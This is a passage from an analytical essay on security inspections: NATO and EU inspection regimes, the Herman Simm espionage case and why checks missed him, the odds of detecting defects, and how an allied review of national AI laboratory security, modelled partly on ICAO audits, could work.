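Most NATO governments have also agreed to a system of EU visits, since 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO. In 2001 the EU adopted security rules that closely followed NATO's. The current rules, which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2013, are more explicit about the need for consent.

The EU Council's security rules use different terms for these checks depending on where they take place. The Council's Secretary-General carries out "inspections" on the Council's own premises and makes "visits to assess" security in other EU bodies. In the member states, the Secretary-General undertakes only "assessments", "jointly and in agreement with the NSA concerned" (the national security authority).

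| | NATO | EU Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who visits a member state | The NOS | The Secretary-General, with help from the Council's security office, jointly with the national authority |
| The host's part | Arranges access through its national authority | Must agree to the assessment |
| Timing | "Periodic" | Periodic, under a yearly programme that the Council approves |
| Who learns the results | The NOS informs the Security Committee and senior officials "as appropriate" | The EU's Security Committee receives the report unless the host's authority asks for it not to circulate |

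The EU's yearly inspection programme is an advantage because a committee of national authorities recommends it, so every government can notice if a country hasn't appeared on it for years. NATO's policy doesn't give its members a comparable list.

The Council of the European Union also has written provisions on how visits are conducted, on the reports and on a checklist. Before a report on a member state circulates, that state's authority checks the draft for factual errors. An authority has the most reason to keep a report from the committee when the report is bad. But if the programme of visits listed eight countries and the committee received only seven reports, the other governments could suspect that the missing one was bad. In NATO, an ally that hears nothing about another ally's inspection can't tell whether it went well or badly.

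The EU's choice of visits by consent is weak evidence that such visits improve security. The EU borrowed much of its system from NATO, and the same officials often work under both systems, as at Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW). The choice is better evidence of what European governments will accept. EU law normally takes precedence over national law, but for classified information the ministers chose rules that members respect "in accordance with their respective national laws".

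### The complaint that NATO reaches too far

In 2002 a scholar of public administration complained instead that NATO's policy had too much influence on its members' laws, and that their citizens weren't allowed to read the policy.

The argument was partly about freedom of information. Before 1966 no NATO member had a law that gave citizens a right to government documents, and by 2001 sixteen of the nineteen members had one. Such laws generally make a document open unless there is a reason to withhold it, while NATO's rules withhold it unless there is a reason to release it. Originator control applied even to unclassified documents.

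This affected domestic legislation. When Scotland drafted its freedom of information law, campaigners objected to a provision that protected information supplied by other governments and international bodies. The Scottish ministers had already agreed with the British defence secretary to respect NATO's policy, and the provision stayed. In December 2001 Canada passed an anti-terrorism law that allowed its government to remove a right of appeal against decisions to withhold information supplied by allies. The justice minister told parliament that the allies would not share information without a guarantee of confidentiality.

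The scholar also objected to keeping the rules themselves secret, arguing that a democracy may keep secrets as long as the public can debate the rules for what stays secret. NATO had told its members to withhold their copies of the policy, so requests for it under several national laws failed.

NATO's security policy can have broad effects even though its inspectors have little power. Governments turn NATO's standards into national law and apply them to their own citizens, while the NATO Office of Security can only ask to see how the standards work in practice. A Canadian who requests a document may be refused under NATO's rules, but a NATO inspector in Ottawa has no authority over the official who refused the request. At worst, a government could use NATO's rules to justify withholding information from its citizens while refusing NATO's own requests on grounds of sovereignty.

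Some of the criticism is out of date. The scholar had to rely largely on the 1964 edition of the policy, whose standards covered every part of government, and acknowledged that this might misrepresent the current policy. Today the inspectors' mandate covers only NATO classified information. But a small country is unlikely to run separate vetting systems for NATO papers and its own, so NATO's standards probably still influence how it vets people for access to either.

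### What NATO has opened and what remains closed

NATO has since released much of what it withheld in 2002. Outsiders could then read no edition of the policy later than 1964. Now they can read corrections to the 1972 edition, stamped as publicly disclosed under a 2008 Council document. NATO has also released the formerly CONFIDENTIAL note that sent the 1980 amendments to the Council for approval.

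The current policy is public too. Like Bulgaria's commission, Estonia's national authority posts directives online, including a translation of NATO's physical security directive, *Füüsilise julgeoleku direktiiv* (2020). Under its cover note, holders must destroy the previous version, which is harder to do with files posted online than with numbered paper copies.

Other policies remain closed. Researchers at Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania needed NATO's cybersecurity standards for a project on AI systems with civilian and military uses. Military contacts confirmed that NATO's policies on information assurance and cyber defence were classified or restricted, according to the university's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026). The researchers also listed NATO's security policy as classified or restricted, although a disclosed copy was already available. The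 mistake suggests that NATO's disclosures have not reached everyone who could use them.

The inspection reports and the NOS's working procedures are largely unpublished, and the public has no enforceable right to see them. Nolen's *Evading Accountability* compares two groups of American troops in Afghanistan. In June 2008, 23,550 served in the NATO-led force and another 19,000 operated independently of it. American law presumes that the public can see records of the independent troops, subject to exemptions, but not NATO's records of the troops in its force. Similarly, an American can ask the Pentagon for its report on a control point and challenge a refusal in court, but has no such right against the NOS in Brussels.

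### Research security in 2026

NATO's newest security policy leaves even more to its members. On 4 December 2026, the allies approved the alliance's first Research Security Policy (NATO, 2026). It is meant to preserve NATO's technological advantage and protect its scientific work from risks such as unauthorised access, foreign interference and the unwanted transfer of knowledge.

NATO's first research security policy preserves researchers' freedom and "respects the prerogatives" of the members' own rules on research security, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO enacts first research security policy to counter foreign interference risks* (2026). NATO has published only a summary of the policy. The article mentions no inspections of member states, but it says the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of legislators from the member countries, will work with them to promote research security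 at home.

NATO has a weaker claim to inspect research than to inspect how members protect classified documents. Its science programme depends on national universities, laboratories and companies, and NATO (2025) acknowledges in its science strategy that the nations' "sovereign policy and funding decisions" shape what the programme can do. Norway can reasonably ask how its allies will protect a secret report it gives them, but it has a weaker claim to ask whom a German university hires for research that Germany paid for, even if NATO may one day depend on the results.

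Much of this research is also unclassified, so the people who do it may not need clearance, and no registry tracks their results. The NOS has no mandate to inspect universities unless they hold NATO secrets. If one country's universities were careless, the other allies would have to persuade that country's government or parliament to act.

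## What inspections can and cannot detect

Even inspectors with a clear mandate can miss the worst failure in a country. From 2004 to 2006 the head of Estonia's national security authority was a Russian agent named Herman Simm. An Estonian court convicted him of treason in February 2009.

### Herman Simm's career

Simm was a policeman in Soviet Estonia and an informant for the KGB, the Soviet security service. He became head of independent Estonia's national police in December 1994, but lost the job the following May over corruption allegations, which he denied. That summer he began working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and on 3 August 1995 he joined Estonia's defence ministry.

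It is not clear why Simm agreed to spy. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010) reports his claim that a former KGB officer approached him in Tunisia and threatened to expose his past. The investigators in Tallinn didn't believe he was blackmailed. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* attributes his treason to money, a need for recognition, and resentment at losing his police job. NATO's investigators thought he might never have stopped working for Moscow.

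The ministry gave him steadily more access. He ran its state secrets office from August 1996 and a larger department for protecting state secrets from February 2001. On 1 June 2004, two months after Estonia joined NATO, he became the ministry's head of security and the country's national security authority. The ministry had taken over the authority's functions in 2001, according to the Estonian National Security Authority, so he was probably doing some of this work before he had the title. He moved to an adviser's post in November 2006 and left it in March 2008, but kept his top secret clearance until that May.

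Simm had also helped build the system he now ran. Eesti Elu, an Estonian newspaper in Canada, reports that he trained in security policy in Britain and was assigned to bring Estonia up to NATO's standard. Some people rated the resulting system above those of older members.

### What he collected for Moscow

The Estonian investigators counted the classified documents that they could prove Simm had collected for the SVR. The figures are minimums.

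| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Foreign states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 | 362 |

He also collected at least 2,908 unclassified internal documents, for a total of 3,294. The Baltic Times' *Toots warns of increasing espionage* (2012) describes 386 of these as EU and NATO papers, but that figure includes the 24 Estonian secrets. The foreign documents dealt with communication systems, data security, intelligence, counter-intelligence and defence policy.

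The number of documents Simm passed on is a poor guide to the harm he did. In 2006, the organisers of a counter-espionage conference in the Dutch town of Brunssum gave participants a CD with the names of known and suspected Russian spies in NATO and details of double agents, and Simm passed it on. A classified 141-page NATO report, described by Schmid and Ulrich, called him the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. Estonian officials were calmer, and the head of the Security Police, Raivo Aeg, said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe", according to *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas 2009). Aeg's service had a reputation to protect, but both judgements can be true, because a spy can do more harm than any predecessor without forcing the alliance to rebuild its systems from scratch.

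### How the allies found him

Simm's second handler, Sergei Yakovlev, posed as a Portuguese businessman and met him around Europe, often during Simm's business trips and holidays. Simm was probably discovered through Yakovlev. In 15min's *Information collected by Lithuania's SSD helped Estonians catch a spy* (2012), Dainius Dabašinskas, a former deputy head of Lithuania's State Security Department, said its officers were watching Yakovlev's contacts when they learned about Simm, and that the operation then moved to Estonia. Dabašinskas had just received an Estonian decoration that some Lithuanians thought undeserved, so he had a reason to stress his own service's part. But the Warsaw Institute, a Polish research group, also says that one of Simm's handlers led Western services to him.

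The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and put Simm under surveillance. The FBI and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, took part in the investigation. Police arrested him on 19 September and found cameras, memory sticks and a computer with pictures of documents he had passed on. None of these accounts credits a security inspection, a document count or a vetting interview with raising the first suspicion.

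### Why the checks missed him

Before Estonia joined NATO, experts examined its system for protecting state secrets and concluded that it met the alliance's requirements, although Simm had probably been spying for about eight years by then.

The public accounts of the Simm case give no dates for NOS inspections after that. Bulgaria, which joined NATO on the same day as Estonia, received four between June 2004 and September 2006. If the NOS treated Estonia the same way, its inspectors came to Tallinn several times while Simm was the national security authority, and he hosted them.

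He also had as much reason as an honest official to want the registries' logs kept tidy and their faults fixed promptly. NATO is more willing to send documents to a country it trusts, and the SVR wanted those documents.

Photographing a document leaves the original in the safe, so the next count finds nothing missing. The counts would have missed most of what Simm took in any case. About two thirds of the foreign documents were CONFIDENTIAL, and the investigators' list includes nothing from the top level, where registries account for every copy. An inspector could have noticed Simm's name in the access records, but a head of security can easily explain why he needs to see classified papers. It might have been more useful to ask why he needed to read intelligence reports when his job was to protect them.

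Vetting also failed to expose Simm. *Simm had security clearance in 2007* (Withers, 2008) reports that Estonia's interior minister, Jüri Pihl, said Simm passed "very serious checks" in the first half of 2007 and that NATO partners had also checked him exhaustively. The Security Police defended its original background check by saying that the Russians hadn't recruited Simm yet. That may be true of the check when he was hired, but by the Security Police's own chronology, he began spying in the summer of 1995 and received his clearance that November. The later checks certainly took place while he was an active agent.

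Pihl said that problems with Simm's personal finances would have led to closer scrutiny. Yet Lobjakas reported that Simm had about half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and took frequent holidays. This looks like a missed warning, though perhaps a less obvious one than it seems in hindsight. The police could prove only 1.3 million kroons in Russian payments, roughly €83,000 over 13 years, which would hardly have paid for all of that. According to Schmid and Ulrich, the BND was also paying Simm well for information about Russians and organised crime in the Baltic states.

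An inspection that relies on the national authority is weakest when that authority is compromised. A dishonest registry clerk can be caught by national inspectors or by the NATO Office of Security (NOS), but Simm was responsible for the national checks and would have known what the foreign inspectors intended to look at. The main protection against someone in his position was another service with its own sources, and even then it took 13 years to catch him.

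### NATO's inquiry

*Estonian Spy Scandal Shakes NATO and EU* (Stark, 2008) reports that the NOS led the alliance's inquiry. If NOS inspectors had given Simm's authority good marks, the office was partly investigating its own work.

Stark's sources in Brussels expected the alliance to make far-reaching changes in how it handled classified material and to search for other leaks in eastern Europe. NATO kept the findings secret, and the parts of the report that later reached the press describe the damage, so outsiders can't tell which changes followed. Estonia moved its national security authority from the defence ministry to its foreign intelligence service in January 2017, but that was more than eight years after the arrest, too long to assume a connection.

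### Other insiders

The Estonian Security Police, which caught Simm, also employed a spy, Aleksei Dressen. He joined in 1993 and ran several of its units while working for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Officers arrested him at Tallinn airport in February 2012, as his wife was about to board a flight to Moscow, and seized a memory stick containing information. His personnel record contained warnings. He had lost his police identity card in 1994, faced disciplinary charges several times, and had his pay cut by 30% for two months in 1999. An inspector might reasonably have asked why he kept getting promoted, but many careless officers have similar records, and very few of them are spies.

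A more recent German case, like Simm's, began with intelligence about the Russian side. In December 2022, police in Berlin arrested a BND official on suspicion of passing secrets to Russia. A friendly foreign service had reportedly come across BND material in Russian hands and warned the Germans. No inspector could have learned this by visiting the official's office.

Insiders can also work outside the security services. Tarmo Kõuts, an Estonian marine scientist, pleaded guilty to spying for Chinese military intelligence, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in March 2021. He had sat on the scientific committee of NATO's maritime research centre and was its vice president from 2018 to 2020. His committee role gave him a legitimate reason to know what NATO's researchers were doing, and a registry has no record of what a scientist remembers from a meeting.

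### Which failures appear in the records

Inspectors are good at finding failures that create a mismatch between two records, or between a record and what is in the room. A dishonest authority can conceal some of these failures more easily than others.

| Failure | What inspectors can compare | How a dishonest authority could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired clearance | The registry's access list and the authority's clearance file | Change the date in its own file |
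| Missing COSMIC TOP SECRET copy | The log, the safe and NATO's dispatch records | Forge a destruction certificate with two signatures |
| Overdue national inspection | The list of sites and the dated reports | Write a report on a visit that never happened |
| Cleared insider who photographs documents | Probably nothing, if the insider's job explains the access | It doesn't need to |

Estonia had ordinary security failures while Simm was in office. The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2005* reports that the foreign ministry had destroyed classified data media without properly registering the destruction. It also describes the theft of a briefcase with secret material from the home of a former defence minister, Margus Hanson, who shouldn't have taken the material out of the security area. These cases led several other institutions to check their own arrangements. The foreign ministry's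 poor records attracted attention, but Simm worked in a different ministry, whose system had satisfied NATO's experts.

Ordinary inspections are still useful. If nobody knows which documents a ministry holds, investigators will have trouble working out what a spy took. Good access records also let them narrow down the suspects once another service reports a leak.

### How many visits are enough

The chance of finding a failure that inspectors can see depends on how many sites they visit and who chooses the sites. The following figures are illustrative, because outsiders don't know how common serious defects are.

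Suppose that 5% of a country's sites have a serious defect, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a serious defect when they visit. Each visit has a 95% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that ten visits all find nothing is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of finding at least one defective site. The inspectors would need 45 visits to raise that chance to 90%.

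| Random visits | If 1% of sites are defective | If 5% are defective | If 20% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 45 | 36% | 90% | Over 99% |

(The formula slightly understates the chances in a small country, because inspectors don't visit the same site twice. With 120 sites, six of them defective, 38 visits are enough for a 90% chance.)

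A short NOS visit that gets to five registries is quite likely to notice widespread neglect but also to miss an isolated problem. A clean result doesn't rule out widespread defects, either. If a quarter of all sites were defective, ten random visits would still find nothing about one time in 18.

These figures are for sites chosen at random. If the host chooses all ten sites and knows which ones are bad, the chance of finding a defect can fall to zero, and making 45 visits instead of ten wouldn't help. If the host chooses five and the inspectors draw the other five at random, the chance is about 23%, the same as for five random visits. The inspectors could draw their sites in Brussels and tell the host only which city they will visit.

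Advance notice has a more mixed effect. If registries use it to fix half of their serious defects, only 2.5% of sites are still defective when the inspectors arrive, and the inspectors need 91 visits for a 90% chance of finding one. Some of those repairs improve security after the visit too, as when a ministry fixes a broken alarm. But the inspectors then don't learn that the alarm was broken for a year without the national authority noticing. They can partly make up for this by concentrating on old records, because an inspection missed last year can only be added to the records by forging the date.

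These numbers hardly matter for detecting someone like Simm. If an inspector has almost no chance of recognising the problem during a visit, more visits barely improve the chance of finding it. A compromised authority also affects every site in the country at once, so inspectors have no sound part of the system to use for comparison.

### Evidence on whether inspections work

National audits can provide evidence about how many sites are inspected. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the DCSA's predecessor had been unable to carry out security reviews at about 60% of cleared company sites in fiscal year 2016. This was a serious supervisory defect, but these were ordinary reviews of contractors, not inspections of NATO control points, so we can't infer from the figure how many NATO documents went unchecked.

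It is harder to measure whether the inspections that do take place prevent leaks. The number of violations found is a misleading guide. In its review of 2008, the Estonian Security Police said it had found no substantial infringements of the rules on protecting state secrets that year, yet the same review has a chapter on Simm, whom the agency had arrested in September. A rise in the number found could mean that security had got worse or that inspectors had started looking more carefully.

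Known spies are also a biased sample, since they are the ones who got caught. Inspections may deter some people from stealing documents or make them give up early, and those successes would not appear in a list of convictions. Other officials may also be spying undetected, as Simm once did, in registries with excellent inspection results.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know which sites the inspectors visited, who chose them, what the inspectors found and how many of the defects the national authority already knew about. They would also need later breach reports from those sites and from similar sites the inspectors hadn't visited. NATO doesn't publish enough for outsiders to make this comparison.

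The NOS could test how advance notice affects what inspectors find by giving some randomly chosen registries four weeks' warning and others one day's, then comparing the findings. The hosts would have to agree, and because each visit covers only a few registries, collecting enough results would probably take several years.

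## How an allied review of AI laboratory oversight could work

An allied review of how governments supervise their AI laboratories would need the same five parts as NATO's system. In late 2026, some of these parts existed for AI in rough form, and researchers had proposed versions of the rest.

| Part | In NATO | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Classified information | Model weights and research secrets |
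| Common standard | The security policy and its directives | A security level with a list of required controls |
| National supervisor | National security authority | National AI security authority |
| Outside inspectors | The NATO Office of Security (NOS) | A small allied office, or another state's inspectors |
| Report and consequence | A confidential report, with no formal penalty | A report to the state, a limited notice to its allies, perhaps trade restrictions |

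The national AI security authority is a hypothetical government body that would have the legal power to enter laboratories, test their security and order repairs.

### Weights and research secrets

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it without paying to train it. Their size makes them easier to guard than paper in one respect. The weights of leading models fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that they are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Herman Simm could photograph a NATO document in a second, but a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy if a laboratory limits the data leaving its secure network to one megabyte per second. An inspector could compare that copying time with how quickly the security staff notice unusual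 traffic, much as NATO's rules compare a safe's resistance with the guards' response time.

An allied review only works if the model weights stay inside the secure network. According to *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

Research secrets are much harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen. An inspector could check who has access to the code, but not what an engineer tells a former colleague in private. A review would therefore probably work much better for weights than for research secrets, so it would make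 sense for allies to start with weights.

### A standard to inspect against

NATO's inspectors can fail a registry because the allies have agreed on what a registry must do. The best-known attempt to set similar expectations for AI began at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defined five security levels according to which attackers a laboratory at each level should be able to stop.

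| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

An inspector can't check directly whether a laboratory would stop a foreign intelligence service, so somebody first has to turn each security level into controls that leave evidence, such as a rule that two people must approve every new copy of the weights. Nevo and colleagues recommended preliminary measures for each level, and other groups have since written more detailed standards.

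*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May 2026, is the most ambitious standard and covers the top security level. It grew out of a task force with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Inspectors would later apply the rules to some of the people who helped write them, as with NATO's Security Committee, and a company may mainly want a standard it can afford.

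RAND itself has worked on a standard for level 3. The agenda for a July workshop, published by the American standards agency NIST (2026), put this standard in the same session as the level 5 work and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft issued that month for NIST and CAISI, compares the threats to AI data centres with existing protection and proposes basic security measures, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

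None of this work has replaced RAND's five levels, and much of it uses the same numbers. IAPS complained in its report that there was no security standard specifically for AI data centres. Governments now have several candidate standards, but they are largely American, and an allied review would need one that other countries had agreed to.

The allies would also have to choose which security level to require. If they chose level 3 because every member could afford it, a state could pass its review and still lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service, which level 3 isn't meant to stop. If they chose level 5, many members might fail for years. NATO deals with this by agreeing on a minimum and letting members do more. For AI, it might be better to base the level on the model, so that a laboratory needs level 5 only for weights that a foreign government would try hard to steal.

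### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Each state would license its own AI developers and data centres, and the organisation would judge whether the state had put the agreed rules into law and could reliably enforce them. This is close to what the NOS does, although the proposal was modelled on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

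In the version they sketched, a state would issue three kinds of licence. One would cover the training and release of models above a certain amount of computation, another the companies that train them, and the third large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to protect the models from attackers and account for every such chip they bought from a manufacturer. Accounting for chips could be very useful to an inspector, because if a manufacturer's records showed 20,000 chips going to a site that wasn't on the national authority's list, the authority would have to explain the omission.

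The scheme also has a penalty, which NATO's lacks. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and they could refuse to export AI chips to those states. States might have to write these restrictions into their own law before they could be certified. Punishment would then follow automatically unless governments acted to stop it. Usually, governments have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues accept that this stronger version would be harder to set up, and that it might unravel if a few large markets left.

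The trade penalty has other weaknesses. A port can turn away a ship, but AI can cross a border as software, so export controls would have to adapt. The threat is also least believable against the countries that matter most. If a review found American supervision poor, Germany would have to stop buying the AI that many of its companies depend on.

Trager and colleagues would have each government inspect its own country's companies, partly for security reasons. If an international body examined the most advanced laboratories, its staff would probably learn technical secrets, and spies could steal its files. Some states might take part mainly to find out what a rival's companies could do. But a small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect its companies.

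### How aviation auditors score a state

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has audited how governments supervise aviation safety. It examines the government authority, not the airlines. When ICAO reports a serious concern about a country, it means the state isn't supervising aviation properly. ICAO warns the public that such a concern doesn't necessarily indicate a defect in any airline or aircraft.

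ICAO divides supervision into eight elements. Five concern what a state has set up:

- an aviation law
- detailed regulations
- an authority with enough staff and money
- qualified technical personnel
- guidance and tools for those personnel

The other three cover how the state uses them to license companies and people, keep checking those it has licensed, and get safety problems fixed. Auditors assess all eight elements with a standard list of questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory result. The audits of 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. If 40 didn't apply to a country because it builds no aircraft, and the auditors were satisfied on 600 of the other 750, the country would score 80%.

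States' average score in ICAO's safety oversight audits rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. States scored higher on their aviation laws (78.3% on average) than on continued checking (63.1%) or fixing problems (57.1%). AI authorities would probably show a similar pattern, because a parliament can pass a law much faster than a new agency can hire people who know how to inspect a laboratory.

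A single overall score can hide weak supervision. Suppose a list for AI had 70 questions about laws, staff and procedures, and 30 about supervision. A state that satisfied the inspectors on all of the first 70 but only ten of the other 30 would score 80%, despite failing two-thirds of the questions about supervision. To avoid this problem, ICAO also calculates one score for the three practical elements and another for the questions that matter most to safety.

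It is less clear how much the audits improve supervision. When ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same states over ten years, it found that 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. ICAO considers this evidence that its programme works, but 44% of these changes were for the worse, and some of the gains may have come from states learning how to answer the questions. Fatal accidents have also become rarer since the audits began, though ICAO attributes this partly to better technology and other safety measures.

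Follow-up seems to help in at least some cases. According to the law firm Deneys, South Africa scored 91.23% in a full audit in 2023 and a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, after ICAO sent a team to check its corrections. NATO's public rules don't require such a return visit.

The United States restricts airlines from countries that supervise aviation poorly. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign aviation authorities and rates each country as complying or not complying with ICAO's standards, as the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains. In May 2019 it gave Costa Rica the lower rating, which barred Costa Rican airlines from starting new flights to the United States, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019). The restriction applied regardless of an airline's own safety record. Airlines therefore have a strong reason to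 press their government to hire more inspectors, and an AI laboratory that couldn't sell abroad because of a weak regulator would have the same reason.

Governments took time to accept the publication of audit results. ICAO did not require the release of audit summaries until March 2008, about nine years after the audits began, and had to overcome strong reservations about how people might interpret them (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

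ICAO's separate audits of aviation security (protection against threats such as bombs and hijackers) are probably a better model for AI, because a detailed report on weak security could help an attacker. Only the audited state gets the report, according to ICAO's *Confidentiality*. The other members see two charts showing how well the state supervises security and how far it complies with the standards.

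ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a faster procedure for immediate dangers. The state receives a written finding within 15 days of the closing meeting and then has at most another 15 days to deal with it. If it doesn't, ICAO tells every member that the state has an unresolved concern, without giving the details. An allied AI review could copy this procedure almost unchanged. A government would know within about a month that an ally had left a serious weakness open, and could decide whether to keep sharing models or chips with it.

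### What there is to inspect in 2026

An allied review of national supervision would need a supervisor to examine in each country, and the United States, where several of the leading laboratories are based, has none with firm legal powers over them. It has a nonbinding accord between the White House and six companies, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models, but there is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal,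 2026).

Allied inspectors could ask the White House task force whether the companies had hired the auditors and what the auditors had found. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the task force can't make it accept the auditor's advice. Moreover, the auditors' job is to monitor the safety of the models, which is different from checking whether somebody could steal the weights.

Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers. When both laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment noted that the published documents would have to explain a company's security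 measures. An inspector could therefore check whether a laboratory had done what it promised. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws could still miss a theft. The California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a foreign agency copied a model and kept quiet about it, the laboratory might not have to report the theft. NATO's rules require a report of a suspected loss before anybody knows whether it did any harm.

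In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice helps companies meet their duties under the AI Act, and its chapter on the most capable models covers security as well as safety. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these duties across the Union, so inspectors reviewing France's supervision of a laboratory in Paris would find many of the relevant files in Brussels.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a proper counterpart to a national security authority. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

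Allied inspectors' work would depend on the bill. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would examine the evaluators' reports and ask what the regulator had done about them. They might also ask how often evaluators move between companies, since those who spend years inside one may grow too close to it. Under the other two bills, the regulator would supervise private testers, who would check the laboratories, so inspectors would need to know how the regulator detected careless testers.

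The regulator would also need enough staff. Commenting on a proposal for federal oversight, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to do the testing. It thought that, because there are about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

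Companies will probably resist outsiders as well. When an earlier bill proposed licensed private auditors, the technology trade group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies would presumably worry even more about inspectors from an allied government than about American auditors.

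An allied review would be largely unable to examine military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excluded it because states often govern it through separate, unpublished rules, and an outsider can't tell whether an unpublished rule exists. If a laboratory kept the same model in a commercial data centre and a military one, inspectors would see only the commercial one. NOS inspections have a similar gap for signals intelligence.

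### A visit to a state with four laboratories

Suppose a country has four laboratories, A to D, and a national AI security authority that inspects each every six months. Three allied inspectors arrive on a Monday for five days.

The visiting inspectors spend the first two days on the authority's files. They read its last two reports on each laboratory and check whether it followed up the problems it had found. They compare its list of data centres with the chip manufacturers' sales records, and ask how many of its inspectors have left in the past year. This part of the visit covers all four laboratories and doesn't require the visitors to see any of the laboratories' code.

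On Tuesday evening they draw two laboratories, C and D, by lot. On Wednesday and Thursday they repeat some of the authority's tests there. For example, they ask laboratory C to show which accounts can read the weights of its best model. The authority reported in March that 12 people had access. The system shows 12 people with access to the main copy, but it also shows a backup that 60 engineers can open.

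The inspectors then watch a laboratory employee try to copy a dummy file, as large as the real weights, out of the secure network. An alarm should go off within minutes. The inspectors need the result of this test but not the weights or the training methods, so they leave with very little information that would be useful to a spy.

The backup is a site defect, and the laboratory can probably fix it in a day. The authority's failure to look for backups when it inspected laboratory C in March is a supervisory defect. If it used the same method at A, B and D, it may have missed the same problem there. On Friday the inspectors ask the authority to check all four laboratories again and to change its method.

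The inspectors could also have missed the backup. If one laboratory has a flaw that the authority overlooked, the inspectors have a 2 in 4 chance of choosing that laboratory. If a recheck finds such a flaw 80% of the time, the chance of finding it in one visit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the flaw persists and each visit is independent, the chance that at least one of three visits finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78.

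| Laboratories rechecked per visit | Found in one visit | Found within three visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 40% | 78% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 80% | 99% |

Inspecting two laboratories on the first visit and the other two on the second would give the inspectors an 80% chance of finding the flaw after both visits, compared with 64% if they drew lots each time. But A and B would know in advance that they were next, and could prepare.

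The figures for three visits may be too optimistic, because they assume that inspectors who miss a flaw once have another 80% chance of finding it next time. If they miss it because their method can't detect that kind of flaw, they will miss it again. Suppose their method always detects 80% of flaws and never detects the other 20%. The chance of finding a flaw in three random visits is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), or 70%. Extra visits can't raise it above 80%, so new inspectors with different methods would help more.

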